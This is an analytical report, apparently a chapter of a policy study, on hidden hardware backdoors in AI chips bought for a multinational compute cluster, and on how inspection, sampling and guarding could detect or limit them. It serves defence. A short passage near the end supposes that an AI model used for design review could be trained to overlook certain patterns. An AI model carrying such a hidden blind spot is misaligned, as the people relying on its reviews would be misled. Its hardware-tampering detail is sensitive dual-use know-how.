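A supplier could use a hidden off switch to disable the cluster only once. If thousands of identical chips failed on the same day, every owner of that model would want to know why, and suspicion would fall on the supplier within hours. The United States wouldn't need a Trojan to stop the half of the cluster on its soil, because it could cut the power. Sabotage by other means may also be much cheaper. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a strike on a key part of a data centre could cost less than $20,000, and the security lead of the $2 billion site they visited thought reopening after such a strike would take at least six months. A hidden off switch is therefore most useful to a supplier that can't get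 near the machines or wants to be able to deny responsibility.

### Who would have to work together

A company acting alone can plant a Trojan, but several companies acting together can hide it better. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates the severity of the threat from different groups of conspirators. The threat scores 10 if the designer, the integrator (who combines the design with parts bought from others) and the manufacturer all conspire. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer.

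The designer matters most because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never set off. A manufacturer has to add the Trojan to a finished layout, which makes it easier to detect. The scale only ranks the threats, so a score of 8 doesn't mean a probability of 80%.

NIST's paper is about roles and not about states, but it is easy to add the states.

| Arrangement | Who could act on one government's orders | Score |
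|---|---|---|
| All three roles in one state, as with Huawei's chips from SMIC | Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| American designer, Taiwanese foundry, as with most Nvidia chips | Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Integrator and foundry in one state, honest designer elsewhere | Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Dividing the work between states therefore helps less than one might hope. A foundry makes whatever circuits the designer sends and has little reason to notice one that shouldn't be there. The designer, however, can compare the finished chip with its own design. When Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, the United States gets some protection against Taiwan, but Japan and Germany get hardly any against the United States.

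The paper leaves out the companies that assemble boards and servers, because nobody can add a Trojan to a chip's circuits after packaging. Sisejkovic and colleagues include them, since an assembler can still add a part to the package or the board. They think an attack by several firms may even be more likely than one by a single firm. In their example, insiders at four stages, from the chip's owner to the aircraft manufacturer, each contribute one piece of an attack on an aeroplane's control unit. In a joint cluster, Taiwan would be well placed to combine stages in this way, because its companies make the chips and assemble many of the servers, so they know which machines are going to the project.

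Part of NIST's argument is that more conspirators would plant more Trojans, which raises the chance that one survives inspection. Suppose inspectors find each Trojan with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three survives is

1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup> = 87.5%

compared with 50% for a single Trojan. But the chance that the inspectors find at least one also rises from 50% to 87.5%. A criminal gang might accept that, but a supplying member has to sit at the same table as its victims afterwards and would probably prefer one very good Trojan to three.

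A government also doesn't need a company's cooperation if it has an agent inside. Hicks points out that a factory in the United States could have spies too, so a supplier's nationality is only a rough guide to who could tamper with its products.

### Laboratory demonstrations

Two academic demonstrations show why hardware engineers worry about backdoors. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a Trojan that adds nothing to the circuit and only alters the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. They designed one for a random number generator modelled on Intel's but did not manufacture it. An attacker who knew about the change would have to try only about 4 billion possibilities instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, which a computer can do easily. The output still passed standard tests of randomness.

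In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan, including Hicks, presented A2, an analog Trojan that can be as small as a single logic gate. They had it manufactured in a working processor, where it let an ordinary program take full control. A2 was stronger evidence than the 2013 work because the researchers tested it in a real chip. But that processor was tiny compared with a modern GPU, and its makers knew the design completely. A GPU has many more places to hide a Trojan, but a foundry would first have to understand a much more complicated circuit.

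### What states have done

The documented operations used simpler methods. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and through it they sold many customers machines whose encryption they could break. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. In 2020, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation after obtaining the agencies' own histories of it.

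This case is the best precedent for a supplying member that weakens its partners' encryption. The customers included the American allies Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, and the Germans were uncomfortable about spying on them. The case also shows the danger of relying on rumours to stop such an operation. After press reports in the 1990s, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had jailed one of the company's salesmen as a suspected spy, soon resumed its purchases.

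The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, instead tampered with equipment during shipping. A 2010 document that Edward Snowden leaked describes how agency staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed hidden implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. A photograph published in 2014 shows workers opening a Cisco package. Cisco complained to President Obama and later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses. Cisco apparently hadn't cooperated or known, so the same thing could happen to a joint project even if every company in its supply chain were honest.

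The clearest example of sabotage is Israel's attack on Hezbollah in September 2024. Israeli intelligence had used front companies to sell the group thousands of pagers with hidden explosives, and it detonated them all on one afternoon, killing at least 12 people and injuring nearly 3,000. Israel could do this only once, and it was already fighting Hezbollah, whereas a supplying member that disabled a joint cluster would give up a partnership.

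None of these operations is known to have used a Trojan in a chip's circuits. It was easier to buy the vendor, set up a fake one or open the equipment during shipping. So a project has good reason to put as much effort into securing shipping and assembly as into defending against the exotic attacks that researchers demonstrate.

### Claims that nobody has settled

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny spy chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and the American and British cybersecurity authorities said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting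 and published a longer version in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. If almost 30 companies had received them, at least one would very likely have surfaced in the past eight years, so the story is probably false as Bloomberg told it, though a smaller operation remains possible. Supermicro still lost about 40% of its market value in a day over the unproven claim.

In other cases, it is disputed or unclear whether a hidden function is a backdoor or a leftover. In 2012, researchers in Cambridge reported a backdoor in an American chip with military uses, but its maker said it was a facility for internal testing. In 2023, the Russian company Kaspersky found that hackers had broken into iPhones with the help of an undocumented feature in Apple's processors. Russia's security service accused Apple of working with American intelligence, which Apple denied, and Kaspersky said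 it didn't know what the feature was for. Almost every complex chip has test modes that expose its inner workings. A supplier could disguise a backdoor as a test mode, and an honest supplier might be unable to prove that a forgotten test mode wasn't a backdoor.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. China's accusation against Nvidia's H20 came without technical evidence. Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in any kind of chip outside the laboratory. They knew only of allegations, such as speculation that Trojans had blinded a Syrian radar system before an air strike. John Hallman of the design software firm Siemens EDA says in Semiconductor Engineering that there are no documented cases, but he calls this "the party line".

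His scepticism is reasonable. A company that found an infected chip might keep quiet to protect its business, and an intelligence agency might do so to protect its sources. Hardware companies share little information even about honest mistakes. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST workshop where a researcher said he had found little public evidence of hardware bugs, compared with thousands of software bugs a year. The lack of confirmed Trojans is some evidence that they are rare, but weak evidence that a particular cluster has none.

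### America's fear of foreign parts

The United States is the country best placed to put backdoors in other countries' AI chips, but Americans also worry a good deal about backdoors in their own. Harris and Harris warn that China could hide sabotage or spying devices in the data centres of a hypothetical American national project to build superintelligence. They worry at least as much about ordinary equipment, such as transformers, power supplies and cooling systems, as about accelerators. Much of this equipment is made in China.

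One of Harris and Harris's examples, the baseboard management controller, also applies to a joint cluster. This small chip on server motherboards monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is switched off. They write that ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of these chips and that every Nvidia DGX server contains one. The controller has privileged access to the rest of the board, so an attacker who took it over would have a good starting point for spying or sabotage. Members negotiating over Nvidia's signing keys could overlook this part because it costs a tiny fraction of the price of a GPU.

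Other parts of the report are harder to trust because it is a work of advocacy that relies on anonymous interviews and has long redacted passages. Harris and Harris call TSMC "likely heavily infiltrated" by China, but their public evidence is a history of trade secrets leaking to China. Stealing a design from a factory is much easier than inserting a working Trojan there undetected.

They also doubt that screening equipment on arrival would stop a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official they interviewed said the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from mine to installation. A joint project can't meet that standard for all its members at once. If the United States made everything itself to be safe from China, the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan would have to trust a single state with every opportunity in the first table.

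### The price of suspicion and of discovery

A supplier may benefit if others suspect a backdoor, even if none exists. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier got 55 out of 100 when the others could earn 30 without it. Suppose they need the installed machines to earn that 30, and could earn only 10 if the supplier switched the machines off. If everyone knew that the supplier could do this, it would get 65. If the others merely thought there was a one in five chance that it could, their expected fallback would be 26 and the supplier would get 57. The suspicion gains the supplier only 2 points, but it takes no effort to create, and the supplier can truthfully deny having a backdoor.

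The others can also respond by isolating the machines or buying elsewhere, and the supplier then loses more than it gained. Rivals can even use suspicion to hurt a supplier. Thubron notes in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* that the United States has for years made similar accusations against Chinese companies such as Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI. No government has published proof of a deliberate backdoor in Huawei's 5G equipment, but after a long American campaign, Britain decided in 2020 to remove all of it by 2027. In a joint project, a member with its own chip industry could use the same argument against a competitor.

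Nvidia's security chief, quoted in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*, argued that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Losing that trust could be expensive for Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, the company's market value fell from a peak of $5 trillion to $3.6 trillion after a scandal in late 2026 involving its chief executive and alleged chip smuggling. That scandal did not involve backdoors, so it is only a loose guide. But if a proven backdoor cost Nvidia the same $1.4 trillion, even a 1% chance of discovery each year would mean an expected loss of $14 billion a year, compared with the $3 billion cost of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example.

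This calculation should deter a company more than a government, because a government might order the backdoor while the company's shareholders bear most of the loss. The loss also depends on whether customers can buy elsewhere. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that parts of China's defence sector still want products with Nvidia technology, although Chinese regulators have warned that the chips may be a security risk. If Chinese military buyers accept that risk, the owners of a joint cluster might keep buying from a supplier they had caught planting a backdoor, at least until they had another supplier.

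Fear of losing future sales restrains a supplier only while it expects those sales to matter. If a member believed that the project was about to build AGI, and that whoever controlled it would dominate the world economy, that member might sacrifice its chip company's reputation to use a backdoor. A backdoor would be most dangerous to the other members at that moment, even if the supplier had left it unused for years.

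## Inspecting chips for hidden changes

The members' best chance of finding such a backdoor is to inspect the chips before they go into the cluster. They have to check that each chip matches its design and that the design itself contains no backdoor. If a Taiwanese foundry adds a Trojan to an American design, the chip will differ from the layout the designer sent, but comparing the two won't reveal a Trojan that the designer put in the layout.

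### Taking a chip apart

A layout file gives the shape and position of everything the foundry should print. To compare a chip with it, a laboratory removes the packaging and then grinds and etches the chip away layer by layer, a process called delayering. It photographs each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, because the features are too small to see with ordinary light. Software stitches thousands of images together and lays them over the layout. Most of the logic consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do one simple operation, so the software can check them one at a time.

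This destroys the chip, and it is slow. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, write that such methods take days to weeks per device. A large GPU would take much longer. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres. If each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres, one layer needs about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels a second (an assumed but realistic speed) would then take

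3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 10<sup>7</sup> = 3.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds

or 38 days. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips, so one microscope would need about ten years for the whole GPU.

One proposal is to image the chip's layers in parallel. A hundred microscopes, each imaging a separate copy of the chip ground down to a different layer, could finish in 38 days. Microscopes with 61 beams already exist and might reduce the imaging time to less than a day. The members would need to buy a lot of expensive equipment and destroy a hundred GPUs to get one complete picture of the chip.

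Inspectors could also image only part of the chip. If the security processor that controls secure boot takes up 1% of the chip's area, one ordinary microscope could image one layer of it in about nine hours. That would be a sensible place to start, but it would miss a Trojan elsewhere on the chip.

### The Red Team study

The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. The red team, playing the attackers, needed chips that differed from their layouts, but nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip. Thorben Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so he altered their layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The blue team, playing the defenders, then looked for the differences without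 knowing what or where they were.

The chips came from four process generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells. According to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, from HGI, the university's IT security institute, imaging the 65-nanometre chip took 4,225 separate images, which together cover about 571,000 cells.

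*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the study's results by generation for the 24 changes that replaced one cell with another. The blue team found all 16 of the other changes.

| Process generation | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 |

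The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes overall, but it missed three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the smallest size tested. With so few cells, the true detection rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells on that chip. The researchers expect better results from a clean room, microscopes built for photographing chips, and machine learning. Dorschel and colleagues question whether imaging can catch every change, even with better equipment.

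The blue team also photographed only the lowest layers, which contain the cells, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds changes in the wiring above them. The method also doesn't cover dopant Trojans, like the one from 2013, because they don't change the visible pattern. Researchers showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal different dopants, but doing this evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

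Today's accelerators are much harder to inspect than any of these four chips. TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and has since introduced six smaller generations, down to the 3-nanometre process that most high-end accelerators should use in 2027. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100 has 98 million. The H100 is also roughly 400 times as large as the inspected area, which was about two square millimetres according to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*.

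The number of false alarms grows with the number of cells. Nvidia doesn't publish a cell count for the H100, but 5 billion is a reasonable guess for a chip with 80 billion transistors. At the study's rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to look at about 1.7 million harmless cells. If each took ten seconds, one person would need more than two working years.

Inspecting a second copy of the chip would rule out many false alarms, because dust rarely lands in the same place on both. If the false alarms on the two chips were independent, fewer than 600 cells would be flagged on both. They wouldn't be fully independent, since some cells are hard to recognise on any copy. Comparing chips also works only for a Trojan that is in both. Even so, a second copy makes the false alarms look like a smaller problem than the missed changes.

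### Methods that leave the chip intact

It would be better to inspect every chip and still be able to use it. X-rays pass through a chip without damaging its structure, and the sharpest X-ray images are nearly detailed enough. In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of about 4 nanometres on a 7-nanometre AMD processor. But they had to cut out a piece a few thousandths of a millimetre across and image it with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. An H100 would yield tens of millions of pieces that size.

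An ordinary laboratory X-ray machine resolves details of about a thousandth of a millimetre (1,000 nanometres). That is too coarse to show transistors but good enough for circuit boards, whose smallest ordinary components are more than a hundred times larger. A project could X-ray every board and compare it with a reference board that its engineers had examined closely. Known tampering by states took place during assembly or shipping, or at a vendor the state controlled, so this cheap check may be valuable despite its poor resolution.

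Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can look into a chip from the back. The engineer Andrew Huang showed in 2023 that this works with fairly cheap equipment. The wavelength λ limits the resolution to about

λ / 2 ≈ 1,000 nm / 2 = 500 nm

and in a 3-nanometre process around ten transistors fit side by side in that space. Infrared images could therefore show that someone has swapped the chip for a different one or added a large block, but they would not show a few altered cells. Even this view may disappear, because Intel has begun to put power wiring on the back of its newest chips and TSMC plans to do the same.

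Electrical fingerprinting measures a chip's power consumption instead of imaging the chip. Power consumption varies with the operations a chip performs, so a chip with different circuits or firmware may draw power in a slightly different pattern. Thummala and colleagues recorded these patterns from microcontrollers (small, simple processors) running a standard program. They trained a neural network only on the patterns of normal devices, and it then flagged devices that deviated. They suggest using the test to decide which devices deserve an expensive examination.

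Thummala and colleagues tested their method on microcontrollers as a proof of concept, and a GPU would be far harder. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would make up one 80-millionth of the transistors in an H100, and most Trojans draw hardly any power until triggered. Two unmodified GPUs of the same model can differ in power use by several per cent. The method looks more promising for the small management chips on server motherboards, which are closer to what they tested.

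Fingerprinting also needs a set of chips known to be clean. If the designer has put the same Trojan into every chip, the neural network will learn to treat the Trojan as normal.

| Method | Finest detail | Time per device | Cost | Is the chip still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscope | A few nanometres | Days to weeks, much longer for a GPU | Very high, plus the chip | No |
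| Synchrotron X-ray | About 4 nm, in a tiny piece | Impractical for a whole GPU | Very high | Not at that resolution |
| Laboratory X-ray | About 1,000 nm | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Yes |
| Infrared camera | About 500 nm | Minutes to hours | Low | Yes |
| Electrical fingerprint | No image | Minutes | Low | Yes |

### How many chips to destroy

Since only delayering shows individual cells reliably, a project would have to destroy a few chips and trust the rest. Suppose a fraction p of the chips contain a Trojan and inspectors open k chips chosen at random. If they recognise every altered chip they open, their chance of finding at least one is

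1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For a 95% chance, k has to be about 3/p. The prices below use the $30,000 per H100 from the earlier examples.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one with 300 samples | Samples for a 95% chance | Price of those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 | $90 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | $9 billion |

For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs worth $3 billion, $9 million is a modest amount to spend on inspection, and even $90 million might be acceptable. The formula doesn't apply to the last row because it assumes a supply much larger than the sample. If exactly one of the project's 100,000 chips were altered, inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. This case matters because a single altered chip could be enough to leak a secret key that all the machines shared.

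If inspectors recognise only a fraction q of the altered chips they open, p × q replaces p in the formula. At the 50% detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nanometres, they would need 600 samples in the first row instead of 300.

A foundry can't easily alter one chip in a thousand. It prints all chips of a model with the same set of masks, so a Trojan in the masks is in every chip, and opening one or two is enough to check for it. To alter only some chips, the foundry would need a second set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for the newest manufacturing processes, and it would probably use that set for whole lots of wafers. A lot is 25 wafers, and each wafer yields around 60 chips the size of an H100, so a lot contains about 1,500 chips. The project's 100,000 GPUs would come from about 67 lots.

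Opening one chip from each of the 67 lots would catch a Trojan present throughout any lot. If inspectors instead drew 67 chips at random from the whole supply, they would have only a 64% chance of including a chip from a particular lot. To sample by lot, however, they would need to know which lot each chip came from, and the foundry keeps those records.

Inspectors could reduce the cost of samples from $30,000 each by taking bare processors before packaging. At reported wafer prices of under $20,000, a bare processor costs around $300 to make, so 300 of them would cost about $90,000. In a shortage, Nvidia would probably also want compensation for lost sales. The project would have to guard the remaining chips during packaging, assembly and shipping, or someone could swap them after the inspection.

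The microscopes may be the larger expense. A single ordinary microscope would take about 31 years to image one layer of 300 GPUs, and a 61-beam machine would take about six months. A realistic plan might be to image a few chips in full and only the most sensitive parts of the other samples.

### Drawing the sample

A supplier that could predict which chips the inspectors would choose could simply leave those unaltered. The members can prevent this by drawing the sample together. Each founder picks a secret random number r and publishes its hash, which commits the founder to the number without revealing it. When all nine hashes are public, the founders reveal their numbers and calculate

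(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>9</sub>) mod N

where N is the number of chips. The result plus one is the serial position of the chip to open. If at least one founder picked its number honestly and everyone reveals, nobody could have steered the result. A founder that refuses to reveal could spoil a draw, so the treaty should penalise this and repeat the draw.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a similar combination of checks for the security chips that would enforce an agreement between states. Overseers would watch production, a party other than the manufacturer would test the chips, and a random sample would go through full imaging. The tester would ideally be an international body, several member states, or both. To get a backdoor through, an attacker would have to tamper with the factory's machines unnoticed, alter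 particular batches, rig the random assignment so that those batches went to a test site it controlled, and avoid detection in the final sample. A company seems unlikely to manage all of that alone, but a state with both the factory and the test site in its territory might.

Members also need a way to test the inspectors. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, suggests hiding some deliberately altered chips in the batch. If the batch contained 20 such chips and the inspectors found them all, members could be 95% confident that the inspectors detect at least 86% of changes of that kind (because 0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05). Manufacturing altered GPUs would be very expensive, but the project could use Moos's method and give the inspectors an altered layout instead.

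Once a laboratory has ground down a chip, nobody can identify it from what remains. If the laboratory claims to have found a Trojan, the supplier can reply that the photographs show another chip. The supplier might be right, since a rival member could invent a Trojan to damage a competitor. The members could reduce this risk by sealing a second chip from the same lot before each inspection, so that another laboratory could repeat a disputed finding. That would settle disputes about a Trojan in the masks, but not about one in a single chip.

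### When the designer is the suspect

These inspections assume that the layout itself contains no backdoor. Hardware security research often assumes this, as the Red Team study did, because it mainly serves designers who don't trust their foundries. Comparing chips with the layout therefore doesn't help members who distrust Nvidia itself.

Baker and colleagues describe what inspectors would need if they didn't trust the designer either. The designer starts with code, which software turns into a netlist (a list of logic gates and the connections between them) and then into a layout. Inspectors would have to check every link:

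1. The designer discloses the code, the netlist and the layout.
2. Inspectors delayer a random sample and confirm that the chips match the layout.
3. They reconstruct the circuit from the layout, which is known as circuit extraction, and confirm that it matches the netlist and contains no extra analog parts like the A2 Trojan.
4. They examine the disclosed design for backdoors.

The chip industry already does circuit extraction, for example to learn why a chip failed or to prove that a competitor has infringed a patent. Inspectors could instead rerun the design software and check whether the code produces the same layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Inspectors would also have to trust the software, which comes mostly from the United States.

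The last step is the hardest because there is no clean original to compare with. Tests can cover only a tiny share of what a chip might do, and a Trojan can be triggered by a single input. Even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit has some property for every possible input. For example, inspectors could try to prove that no input makes the security processor reveal its private key. The proof covers only the properties they thought of and only what the netlist describes, so it wouldn't rule out a stray radio signal. It also takes a lot of work. Around 2009, researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The design code of a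 modern GPU is far longer, so for now formal verification seems realistic for a security processor or a random number generator but not for an entire accelerator.

Delay would be a problem even if the project could afford the inspections. Performance per chip is growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, so a design review that delayed every purchase by a year would leave the project buying chips with about 63% of the performance of those its rivals were installing. Inspectors could avoid much of the delay by starting before production, but the vendor would then have to show them designs it hadn't announced.

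If inspectors find a backdoor in the hardware, they usually can't patch it. Baker and colleagues suggest not using the chip, or using other methods to verify what the cluster is doing. This is a good reason to make the review a condition of the purchase, since a project that has already installed $3 billion of chips will be tempted to accept the explanation that the backdoor was an honest mistake.

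### The price of showing the design

Nvidia would have to show its chip designs, which are among its most valuable secrets, to inspectors working for nine governments, some of which have their own chip companies to support. The layouts also contain standard cells that TSMC, the foundry, lets customers use under confidentiality agreements, and blocks licensed from other firms. The review might therefore need the consent of companies that gain nothing from the project.

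Baker and colleagues think disclosure may harm the vendor less than it first appears. Customers would have more confidence in a chip that outsiders had examined, and the vendor might have less left to lose because spies have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip technology. Nvidia is unlikely to accept the second argument, since a foreign competitor could develop a product more easily from an official copy than a thief could from stolen files. A project could start by examining only the parts that hold keys and check firmware, and do so on the vendor's premises.

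Cryptography might allow inspectors to check a design without seeing it. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a way to do this for licensed blocks. A buyer could verify a block's properties before paying, without the seller revealing the design or either of them trusting a third party. The method uses SAT solvers, which search for inputs that make a logical formula true. If the formula describes a violation and the solver shows that no input satisfies it, the violation can't happen.

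A joint project would want confidential checks of whole accelerators, which are much larger than the blocks that firms trade. Baker and colleagues also point out that such checks are secure only on hardware and software that the verifier already has other reasons to trust. Inspectors who use an Nvidia GPU to check Nvidia GPUs for hidden changes are already assuming that the GPU running the check can be trusted.

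### Checking a design with AI

The main obstacle to checking a large design is the amount of skilled labour it takes, which AI could reduce. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to use language models for such checks and adds an experiment on NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The experiment covered the block that receives configuration commands and forwards them to the rest of the chip. The paper's automated system listed what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote tests for it.

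In simulation, the block accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission. It forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address. The missing check may be harmless, because a chip that contains NVDLA can check permissions before a command reaches this block. Hasan and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a vulnerability in complete products.

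The experiment shows that AI can do useful parts of a security review, but it gives little evidence about whether AI can find backdoors. The missing check was visible in published code, whereas a hostile designer would try to disguise a backdoor. The system also examined only one block of a design that is small compared with a data-centre GPU. Hasan and colleagues stress that engineers must confirm the AI's output with simulation and formal reasoning. AI may still change the economics of inspection considerably, since Baker and colleagues expect that it could make formal verification cheaper and applicable to more complex designs.

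A joint project would want to run these reviews on its own cluster, but a backdoor in the cluster's chips could alter the results. If a company in the supplying state trained the AI model used for the review, it could also have trained the model to overlook certain patterns. Running the review on chips from several designers, with models from several countries, would make such tampering harder, but most of the best chips and many of the best models are American.

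The members could also insist on results that other machines can check. If the AI finds a backdoor, it can provide the input that triggers it, which anyone can test in a simulator. If it concludes that a block can't leak a key, it can write a formal proof. Finding the proof may take a whole cluster, but a short program on a twenty-year-old computer might be enough to check it. If the AI only reports that it found nothing suspicious, the members have nothing to check and should give the report little weight.

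### Who should inspect

No method so far covers every case. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford survey, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) also find that no single technique gives sufficient protection across the whole process from design to manufacturing. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would do the verification, and methods of sharing data without revealing secrets would help overcome the industry's secrecy.

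The members of a joint cluster could X-ray every board, test every chip electrically, delayer one chip from each lot, and reserve a full design review for the parts that hold keys or control other chips. Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If delayering misses half of all Trojans and an electrical test misses 80%, the two together miss 40%, provided their failures are independent. But a designer who knows both tests can build a Trojan that passes both, so the members shouldn't rely much on percentages multiplied this way.

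A neutral inspector may be hard to find, because most of the expertise is in the supplier states. Canada is probably the best candidate among the nine founders. It supplies little of the hardware apart from some server assembly. It also has TechInsights, an Ottawa company that specialises in taking chips apart and identified the SMIC processor in Huawei's 2023 phone. But Canada depends heavily on the United States for trade and defence. Switzerland, which has a synchrotron and no seat in the project, might be more independent. Ilhan and colleagues hope that shared verification could work even between geopolitical competitors. A laboratory that China also accepted would be more credible than one run by an American ally.

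### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Arms control experts have worked for decades on a similar problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads, inspectors want to measure the radiation from each one, but the full measurements would reveal how the warhead works. The usual solution is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the measurements and displays only a green or red light. The host country has to be sure that the instrument doesn't store or transmit its secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. Neither side would trust an instrument that the other brought.

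The United Kingdom and Norway began working on warhead inspections together in 2007 and rehearsed one with a mock weapon in 2009. They designed a simple information barrier jointly, so that both knew how it should work. Joint design doesn't prove that a particular instrument matches the design, so the two sides can build a pool of identical instruments. The inspectors choose some at random to take home and dismantle, and choose another for the measurement. They have to make these choices before the measurement, because the host won't let an instrument leave after it has been near a warhead.

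Researchers at Princeton later built an information barrier that used the 6502, the processor of the Apple II. The chip's designers in the 1970s had no reason to sabotage warhead inspections, and it has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine with an ordinary microscope.

A joint project could apply the idea of using 1970s processors to the computers that inspect its chips, though not to those that train a frontier model. A vendor might agree to let a closed system compare photographs of a chip with the secret layout if the system reported only where they differed. Both sides would have to trust that system, but it could be simple. Dorschel and colleagues did all the computing for their analysis of the four Red Team chips on one laptop in less than two days, plus some manual checking. An H100 with 5 billion cells would take over 3,000 times as long, so a hundred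 such laptops might need about 50 days. The members could buy old or ordinary computers from several countries and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

Random selection works less well for accelerators. Suppose a host supplies ten radiation detectors and has rigged one. The inspectors dismantle five and use one of the others, so they have a 50% chance of finding the rigged detector and only a 10% chance of using it. Rigging more doesn't help the host, because the inspectors become more likely to find one. But a joint cluster uses nearly every chip it buys. If one of its 100,000 GPUs is altered and inspectors open 300, the altered GPU has a 99.7% chance of ending up in the cluster.

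## Running a cluster on hardware that is not fully trusted

An altered GPU that passes inspection still can't do most kinds of harm on its own. It needs a channel to send out any stolen data, and often a signal to trigger the backdoor. The owners control the building, the cables and the order in which jobs run, so they can limit what a backdoor does even if they never find it.

The cluster's owners may have to use hardware they do not fully trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states such as the United States and China could check each other's AI work. One option is to re-run parts of that work in a data centre that both trust, perhaps in a neutral country. Both states would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. Scher and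 Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, find it unclear how they could get it. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than the best AI hardware.

A joint cluster has the same problem on a larger scale. A facility that only re-runs samples can be small and slow, but a joint cluster has to compete with the best in the world, so its owners have to use chips they can't fully check. Earlier work mostly set this difficulty aside. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes monitoring AI training through records kept on the chips, calls supply-chain attacks a major global issue but leaves a full solution outside its scope. No inspection technique is sufficient either, so the best hope is that several layers of standard security might be enough even with insecure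 AI chips, a possibility Scher and Thiergart mention briefly.

### Guards from more than one member

Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" that two states guard. One state supplies, guards and runs the chips, so it can trust the results. The other state, whose secret data goes into the cluster, controls the room around it. Its guards can block stray cables, build a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that stops radio waves), search people for storage devices as they leave, and check what the screens show. Someone could still bribe the guards, but every data centre that holds secrets already runs that risk.

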